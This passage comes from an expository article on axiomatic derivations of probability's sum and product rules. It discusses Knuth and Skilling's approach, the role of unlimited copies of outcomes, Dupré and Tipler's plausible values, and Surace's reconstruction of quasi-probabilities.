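The proof of the sum rule builds a scale by counting outcomes that all have the same value. Strict order makes two of them more plausible than one and three more plausible than two, so we may relabel these values as 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever numbers the reasoner was using. If three copies of another type of outcome, d, are exactly as plausible as five of the original outcomes, then one copy of d must lie strictly between one original and two. Otherwise three copies would match at most three originals or at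 least six. We may therefore put d at 5/3.

Even when no numbers of copies match exactly, comparisons narrow down the value. One example compares outcomes with values 1, √2 and √3 to a new outcome whose value is √5. Comparisons with up to ten copies place the new value between 2.2360 and 2.2372, and a thousand copies fix it to ten decimal places.

This procedure does not require values to vary smoothly. Knuth and Skilling give the example of writing each value in binary and reading the digits in base 3, which turns 5⅜ (101.011 in binary) into 10 4/27. The new scale has jumps everywhere, but it preserves the order, so we can convert it back and add as before. The procedure does require strict order. Without it, G could return the larger of its two inputs, as in possibility theory, and still be associative.

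### What a finite set of outcomes leaves out

A ranking of events built from five outcomes can satisfy all three axioms and still have no additive scale. Suppose the outcomes a, b, c, d and e have weights 10, 5, 11, 6 and 12, and the 32 events are ranked by total weight. Four pairs tie: {a, d} with {b, c}, {b, e} with {c, d}, {c} with {b, d}, and {b, c, d} with {a, e}. Every other tie comes from adding the same outcomes to both events in one of these pairs.

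Breaking each tie by making the first member slightly less plausible than the second gives a ranking of the kind that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found, which no weights on the outcomes can reproduce. Yet if we number the events from 0 to 31 in this order, the numbers satisfy the axioms in every case that can be formed from five outcomes.

The proof excludes this ranking by allowing "arbitrarily many atoms of arbitrarily many types". Atoms are outcomes, and those of one type have equal values. In Hardy's argument, a single extra copy of c was enough for a contradiction. In the LessWrong thread *foundations of inference*, which discusses a version of the paper, one commenter found it suspicious that a finite set of outcomes should come with an unlimited supply of equal ones. The supply serves the same purpose as Terenin and Draper's assumption that an experiment can be repeated. Skilling and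 Knuth (2017), in *The symmetrical foundation of Measure, Probability and Quantum theories*, list it openly as a property called "limitless", and explain that they mean only the freedom to include more objects, not an infinite limit.

They also list commutativity, which the earlier paper had claimed as a consequence. The same commenter had pointed out that with only two outcomes, of values 1 and 1.01, G could return 2.02 in one order and 2.03 in the other. This doesn't affect probability, since "a or b" and "b or a" are the same event, but it shows that commutativity follows only if there are copies. Falmagne (2012), in *On a bounded version of Hölder's Theorem*, uses a version of the classical theorem on additive scales that doesn't assume arbitrarily large elements and in which commutativity is an independent axiom.

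With an unlimited supply of copies, infinitesimals become a problem again. Another example from the thread adds the whole parts of two values but combines their fractional parts so that the combined fraction always stays below 1. Ten copies of 0.1 give about 0.64, and a thousand give about 0.996. This G is associative and strictly increasing, but no additive scale fits it, because on such a scale enough copies of any positive value exceed any other value.

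Knuth and Skilling exclude this case with an assumption that appears in their proof but not among their axioms. They assume that no outcome is so weak that its copies never have a measurable effect, or so strong that one copy overwhelms everything else.

This assumption isn't quite enough. With the same G and outcomes of values 1 and 1.1, neither outcome overwhelms the other, but n copies of the second always lie between n and n + 1 copies of the first. An additive scale that puts the first outcome at 1 would have to put the second above 1 but below 1 + 1/n for every n, which is impossible. A condition like Arnborg and Sjödin's separability would exclude this example.

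The gap matters only if one scale has to cover every number of copies. For up to N copies, we can assign the second outcome the value 1 + 1/(2N), so the sum rule still holds on any finite domain to which copies could be added.

Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, describe this line of work as "a conceptual programme rather than a proved theorem". That description is fair to the theorem as stated but too harsh on the finite version, whose two authors think it is all that practical inference needs.

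### From sums to products

For the product rule, Knuth and Skilling turn to nested events. If U3 lies inside U2 and U2 inside U1, they assume that some function gives Bel(U3|U1) from Bel(U3|U2) and Bel(U2|U1). This function is Cox's F, so they have postponed the conjunction rule, not avoided it. By this stage, however, plausibilities add under every condition, and therefore

F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z).

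Reichenbach had already used this equation and solved it by differentiating. The newer proof instead cuts an event either into equal halves or by the golden section, into parts of about 0.618 and 0.382, where the smaller part is to the larger as the larger is to the whole. Associativity provides a scale on which F adds, and on that scale each kind of cut lowers any value by its own fixed distance. The ratio of the two distances is irrational, so combinations of cuts come as close as we like to any distance. The scale must then be a logarithm, and F is multiplication.

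Both cuts have to be possible under every condition, and the proof treats its three variables as independent real numbers. Halpern's Bel₀ shows that this is a real assumption, because it satisfies the axioms as far as they can be tested on twelve points. Like the sum rule, the product rule needs extra outcomes.

Skilling and Knuth get the product rule more directly. They argue that an object is composed of its parts in the same way whatever larger object contains it, and conclude that the value of X within Z is p(X) f(Z), where p(X) is the weight of X and f depends only on Z. But the premise implies only that values add under each condition, which is already true of Bel₀. The conclusion also requires that the value of X within Z depend on X only through its weight. Bel₀ violates this requirement, because excluding point 12 changes how points 10 and 11 compare.

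### Plausible values for unknown quantities

Dupré and Tipler avoid F by extending the theory from propositions to quantities. An unknown is a quantity whose description guarantees that it has a definite value but may not tell us what the value is. One of their examples is Beethoven's weight in pounds at noon on his fifth birthday. The plausible value PV(X|C) is the value we should assign to the unknown X when we know C. A proposition A has an indicator I_A, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The plausibility of A is the plausible value of I_A.

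Their 2006 preprint, which an article followed in 2009, numbers nine axioms, some of them alternatives to others. It recommends three:

- Order: if C implies that X is at most Y, then PV(X|C) is at most PV(Y|C).
- Change of units: PV(aX + b|C) = a PV(X|C) + b. For example, someone whose plausible value for the temperature outside is 20 degrees Celsius should also say 68 degrees Fahrenheit.
- The "Cox axiom": for fixed A and C, PV(X·I_A|C) depends on X only through PV(X|A and C). Here X·I_A is a quantity that equals X if A is true and 0 otherwise.

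To see how the product rule follows, roll a fair die and consider a ticket that pays $1 if the roll is even and at most 4. Given "at most 4", the indicator of "even" has plausible value 1/2, and so does a guaranteed 50 cents. By the Cox axiom, the ticket therefore has the same plausible value as one that pays 50 cents on "at most 4". By the change of units, this is half the value of a $1 ticket on "at most 4", or 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The general proof is just as short. If r stands for PV(X|A and C), then

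PV(X·I_A|C) = PV(r·I_A|C) = r PV(I_A|C).

The indicator of "not A" is 1 − I_A, so the plausible value of "not A" is 1 minus that of A. The proof doesn't use associativity, continuity or density.

### Does the rescaling axiom contain the product rule?

Knuth and Skilling group this approach with those that assume additive or multiplicative behaviour. The change-of-units axiom does involve multiplication, since it requires a ticket that pays r dollars on A to be worth r times a ticket that pays one dollar on A, but this alone does not imply the product rule. The table compares four rules for assigning plausible values from ordinary probabilities. All four satisfy the order axiom and give a known quantity its own value.

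| Plausible value | $1 ticket on a fair coin | Multiplying by a | Adding b | Cox axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Median | $0.50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cube root of the average cube | $0.79 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logarithm of the average exponential | $0.62 | No | Yes | Yes |

The median converts correctly when the units change but fails the Cox axiom. Suppose A has probability 0.6. Given A, a guaranteed dollar and a 60 per cent chance of a dollar both have median 1. If both pay only when A is true, the first pays a dollar with probability 0.6 and has median 1, while the second pays a dollar with probability 0.36 and has median 0.

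The cube root of the average cube satisfies the product rule, but it gives each proposition the cube root of its probability. This is one of the rescalings Cox allowed, but the requirement about adding b excludes it.

The last rule can also describe how someone whose beliefs are ordinary probabilities values tickets. She values the $1 ticket at 62 cents and a $2 ticket at $1.43. If she counted the $1 ticket's payout in cents, she would value the ticket at about 99 cents, so her valuation depends on the unit.

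The change-of-units requirement therefore determines the average, and with it the probability scale, which Cox had left to convention. The requirement is easy to accept for temperatures and sums of money, but harder to justify for a proposition, which has no units and for which 1 and 0 are only labels.

The preprint replies to Halpern that his example violates this axiom. But if we extend Bel₀ to unknown quantities by averaging, the extension allows changes of units and violates the Cox axiom instead. Given {10, 11}, a $1 ticket on point 10 and a guaranteed 60 cents are equally valuable. Given {10, 11, 12}, the $1 ticket is worth (3 − δ)/19 dollars, but 60 cents payable on "10 or 11" is worth 3/19 dollars. The Cox axiom therefore rules Bel₀ out. It can do so on twelve points because the axioms also cover tickets with every possible payment, which provide the inputs to F that a finite set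 of events does not.

Dupré and Tipler also show how much follows from assuming that a rule exists. If PV(X + Y|C) depends only on the plausible values of X and Y, it must be their sum, because it is their sum when X and Y are known. They point out that the same argument about products would make PV(XY|C) equal to PV(X|C) times PV(Y|C), which is generally false. If X and Y are both the indicator of heads for a fair coin, XY is that same indicator, so its plausible value is 1/2, not 1/4. The assumption that a rule exists therefore needs its own defence, and so does the same assumption in Cox's axiom.

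### Values without an order

Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, doesn't assume that the values have an order. The motivation comes from quantum physics, which uses quasi-probabilities, numbers that add up to 1 but may be negative or complex. In this paper, a universe is a finite set of statements that obeys classical logic. A valuation V can give each statement any complex number. Every universe lies inside a larger one, where its statements keep the same values.

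There are five principles:

1. Two of the numbers stand for "true" and "false", so that classical truth assignments are special cases. The impossible statement always has the value for "false".
2. In a universe with at least two outcomes, the values of all the other statements determine the value of each statement.
3. The rule for working out a value depends only on the number of outcomes in the universe and in the statement, not on their names.
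4. Any partial assignment of values that breaks no such rule extends to a full valuation.
5. If all the outcomes in a statement have the same value, the value of the statement determines the whole valuation.

In a universe with just the outcomes a and b, the second and third principles give a function G that yields the value of "a or b" from the values of a and b, and another function that recovers the value of a from the values of b and "a or b". G therefore cannot be the maximum, because if b and "a or b" both had the value 1, a could have any value up to 1. Adding a third outcome to the universe makes G associative.

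The fourth principle lets outcomes take any values. The fifth in effect lets us divide any value into n equal shares in exactly one way. It is Surace's counterpart to Knuth and Skilling's unlimited copies.

The representation theorem states that some one-to-one relabelling of the complex numbers turns G into addition. The relabelled valuation is called a pre-probability. The relabelling need not preserve an order or be continuous, so the theorem gives no information about size. Its conclusion is therefore weaker than Cox's, whose change of scale is continuous. The same proof works for real numbers and even for quaternions.

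### From pre-probability to probability

Different additive scales can represent the same valuation. Any one-to-one relabelling a with a(x + y) = a(x) + a(y) turns one such scale into another, and some of these relabellings are very irregular. The atom in the earlier example decays within half an hour with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, and survives with probability 1/√2, or about 0.707. Some additive relabellings leave all rational numbers unchanged and exchange √2 with −√2, which turns these probabilities into about 1.707 and −0.707. The new values still add up to 1, and the five principles give no reason to prefer either pair.

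This cannot happen with rational values. Once the certain statement has the value 1, an additive relabelling must leave 1/2, 1/3 and every other fraction unchanged. Surace therefore defines a quasi-probability as a pre-probability with rational values in which the certain statement has the value 1. (The valuation that makes every statement false also counts.) Admitting irrational values requires the relabellings to be regular. Continuity at a single point is enough for real values, while for complex values the paper requires the relabellings to be holomorphic, meaning differentiable in the complex sense. The only relabellings left are then multiplications by a constant, and giving the certain statement the value 1 fixes that constant. So the sum rule doesn't require continuity, but irrational probabilities, such as the usual probability of an atom's decay, do.

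A quasi-probability can still make conditioning impossible. In one of the paper's examples, two binary variables A and B have joint values 0.3 and −0.3 when A is 0, and 0.6 and 0.4 when A is 1. The event "A is 0" has the value 0, so conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. The paper characterises probabilities as the quasi-probabilities that remain quasi-probabilities after restriction to any statement, and its formal definition requires them to be non-negative.

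These two descriptions do not quite agree for a single universe. If two outcomes have the values 2 and −1, no possible statement has the value 0, so every restriction works. The example fails only in a larger universe, where we may split the first outcome into two of value 1 each, and joining one of these with the outcome of value −1 gives the value 0. Embedding in larger universes therefore also excludes negative values.

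To condition on t, Surace keeps only the statements that imply t and rescales so that t has the value 1. This gives P(s|t) = P(s)/P(t) for any s that implies t, and the product rule follows directly. Bel₀ cannot arise because all conditional values are computed from a single valuation.

Surace describes Cox and Jaynes as imposing consistency, with mild regularity assumptions, on a function w(A|B) of two statements, and then converting it into a probability. Surace instead starts with values without conditions, then introduces addition, then conditional values, and adds regularity only if one wants irrational numbers. But Cox's plausibilities always depend on a condition, and he had to derive how plausibilities under different conditions are related, which the universal valuation provides from the start.

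| Derivation | Values | Order | Continuity | Enlargement of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth and Skilling | Real numbers for events, and for pairs of an event and a condition | Strict: adding the same exclusive event to two others preserves which is greater | Not assumed, but no outcome may be negligible or overwhelming | Unlimited outcomes of equal value |
| Dupré and Tipler | Real numbers for unknown quantities; a known quantity has its own value | If X is at most Y, so is its plausible value | Not assumed; values must follow every change of units | No new events, but every real multiple of each indicator |
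| Surace | Complex numbers for statements, from one valuation without conditions | None, until probabilities have to be non-negative | Needed only for irrational values | Every universe lies in a larger one, and outcomes may take any values |
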